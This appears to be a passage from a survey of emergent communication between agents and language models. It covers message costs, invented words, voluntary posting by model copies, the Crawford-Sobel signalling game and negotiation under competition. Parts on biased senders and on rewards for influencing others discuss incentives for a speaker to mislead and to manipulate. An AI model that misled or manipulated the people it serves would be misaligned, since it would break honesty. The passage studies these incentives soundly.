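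In the last version, the listener received a message only if it used a turn to ask for one instead of moving. These pairs learned as reliably as those with free messages and said the least. Without memory, a listener that could see ahead needed to ask twice, once at each junction, and asked 2.06 times on average. A listener that could see nothing needed to ask at all nine steps and asked 9.76 times.

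A rough calculation suggests why the delay from asking did so little damage. The agents valued a reward 1% less for every step it took to get it, so reaching the target in 9 steps was worth 0.914 and reaching it in 11, with two requests, was worth 0.895. Each request therefore lowered the value of the reward by about 0.009. The smallest fixed penalty was almost the same, at 0.01, but it applied from the first message, whereas the delay lowered the reward only once the pair could reach the target.

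Listeners with memory could have asked for the whole route at the start, but they also asked mainly at the junctions. In a separate test, speakers that had to give all their directions at the start took longer to develop a successful code, and the best pairs with a single symbol needed at least 12 steps to reach the target. Agents apparently learn messages more easily when they can act on them at once.

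Penalising messages from the start also hampered learning in the earlier experiment on word length. The evidence that making messages take up time helps comes only from this paper, though the benefit appeared in all three mazes that Kalinowska and colleagues tried. In some of them, pairs that had to spend turns on asking took slightly longer routes. The design also gave the listener control of the conversation. Some of the benefit may come from that change, since the listener could detect when it was lost and a speaker penalised for messages couldn't.

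### Short messages between language models

Models that already know a language can shorten their messages without any training. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to describe one of ten pictures so that another copy of the same model could find it. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or arrangements of simple shapes. When limited to one word, GPT-4o invented a word for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of the shape pictures. Some of these words, such as "Surfdog", were easy to understand, but others, such as "blorple", were not. When allowed two words, it invented almost none.

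This behaviour depended on the model. Qwen2-VL invented no words. Pixtral invented the most for flags, at 75%, but its partner found the right flag only 9% of the time, about the same as guessing. So a tight limit can lead a model to make up words, but a new word helps only if the other model can work out what it means.

Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to devise a concise language for each set of pictures and gave the partner its definitions. With descriptions of about ten characters, the partner found the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length. The new language also improved performance on photographs, but it did not reliably beat English on pictures of shapes. Partners that didn't know about the new language did worse, by 10 to 15 points on flags and 30 to 40 on shapes. The models followed instructions and received no training in this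 experiment, so no reward shaped the words. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

### Whether agents write at all

The cost of talking and the need for it also affect whether agents communicate at all. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) gave five copies of a model a task that each could do alone. Each copy had to write code that predicted the values of eight unknown mathematical functions, and could test each function only a limited number of times. Its instructions were to maximise its own score. They mentioned a shared message board, but not the other agents, and didn't ask it to post anything.

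The researchers tested 13 models. The next table shows some of the results when all five copies had the same functions and eight tests for each. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0.5 is what a model would get by always predicting the average.

| Model | Messages per run | Gain in score from the board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | 0.113 |
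| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | Little or none |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | None |

The five copies of Argon improved from 0.629 to 0.943, the highest score of any model. They planned together before using up their tests. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold off testing until it had finished screening the inputs, and they then divided up what remained. The copies of Astra and Sol mostly ran their own tests before pooling the results. The copies of Fable mainly posted summaries when they had finished, and hardly any copies read them.

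Eichhorn and colleagues then varied how many functions the copies had in common and how many tests they could make, using Luna, Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra. Luna never posted, but the other four models all posted more when the copies shared functions. With 16 tests for each function, Sol's agents posted about equally often before they first read another agent's message, 3.4 times per run when they had no functions in common and 3.6 times when they shared all eight. After that, they posted 7.7 times with no functions in common and 31.8 times with all eight shared. The agents that shared functions kept writing once they found that the others' results were relevant to their own work.

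The number of tests had less consistent effects. Research on human social learning predicts that people rely on others more when learning alone is hard, and Terra and Fable did post more when they had fewer tests. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 tests and less with 4, although pooling would still have helped, since five agents with four tests each have 20 results between them. In the runs the researchers read closely, agents with only four tests asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they shared functions. With 32 tests, some agents decided they didn't need help.

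Posting was free and no agent had a reason to hide or distort its results. The experiment also covered only one kind of task and groups of identical models. Within those limits, the effect of overlap held for every model that communicated, but the effect of scarcity depended on the model.

### When the speaker wants something different

A shared reward gives both agents a reason to make messages as informative as the task requires. If their interests differ slightly, the speaker has a reason to mislead, and the listener has a reason to discount what it hears. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information the speaker can still convey.

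In the simplest version of their model, the sender knows a number $t$ that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number $a$. The receiver loses $(a-t)^2$, so it wants $a$ to equal $t$. The sender loses $(a-t-b)^2$, so it wants $a$ to equal $t+b$, where $b$ is the sender's *bias*. For example, the sender could be an employee who knows what budget a project needs and always wants a slightly bigger one.

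The sender can't report $t$ exactly. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add $b$ to each one, and the receiver would learn to stop believing them. What can survive is a code that divides the range into intervals and names only the interval. The receiver, knowing only the interval, does best by choosing its midpoint. For the code to be stable, a sender whose number falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Call three successive cut points $t_{i-1}$, $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$. The sender's preferred number, $t_i + b$, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints:

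$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ intervals and the lowest has length $d$, the lengths must add up to 1:

$$N d + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since $d$ has to be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, $N(N-1)$ must be less than 10, so there can be at most three intervals (3 × 2 = 6, but 4 × 3 = 12). With three intervals, the first has length $d$ = 2/15 and the others are 5/15 and 8/15 long, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. The sender can in effect say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the receiver responds with 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15.

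Because the sender always wants a higher number, a low report is easier to believe, and the low message can be more precise than the high one. The number of useful messages falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Sender's bias | Most messages that a stable code can have | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

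With one message, the receiver learns nothing and always chooses ½. In the games with a shared reward, a pair could escape pooling if both agents changed together. Here the conflict forces some pooling, even though the channel could carry any number of messages. Codes with fewer messages than the conflict allows are also always possible, including one in which the receiver ignores the sender. The theory therefore sets an upper limit on what the messages can convey, but it doesn't show that agents will learn a code that reaches it.

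### Agents that learn under competition

Early experiments with learning agents suggested that they might not learn to communicate at all unless they cooperated. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents bargained over how to divide a set of goods. They could send *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. The agents learned to negotiate with these messages when each one's reward included the other's, but not when each was rewarded only for its own outcome. Lazaridou and Baroni report similar failures when self-interested agents faced social dilemmas, situations in which each gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way.

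Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the range between full cooperation and full conflict, using a modified sender-receiver game in which they could adjust how far the two agents' interests differed. With standard learning algorithms, communication emerged even when the agents were partly in competition, in proportion to how much they cooperated. This agrees with the direction of Crawford and Sobel's result. They also revisited the negotiation game and concluded that messages emerge there only if both agents benefit from them. After a small change to the game, competitive agents did learn to communicate. The failure of selfish agents to talk in the negotiation game therefore came partly from the game itself, but the link between common interest and informative messages appears in both the theory and the experiments.

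Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which a sender influences the receiver for its own benefit. Lazaridou and Baroni describe rewarding an agent for how much its messages change what others do. This can get agents talking, but it would reward manipulation, such as a successful lie, as well as useful information.

Language models begin with a language and negotiating habits, and they benefit from talking even when they compete. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models had to claim shares of a limited supply. When the models competed, they kept their claims within the supply in 21.8% of rounds without messages and in 69.5% with several exchanges of messages. Talk also raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. Competing agents still share some interests, because both lose if they claim too much. But only 33.0% of competitive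 rounds with talk reached the best joint result, compared with 70.2% when the agents' interests were compatible.

Competition can also come from outside the pair. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) added a second team to the question-and-answer game of Kottur and colleagues. The teams competed through their rewards, and the researchers also tested letting them overhear each other and share tasks. Teammates still shared the same goal. Competing teams developed a language faster than a pair that played alone and did better on new objects. This is one study of one game, but it is consistent with the negotiation results, since a rival team gives partners no reason to mislead each other.
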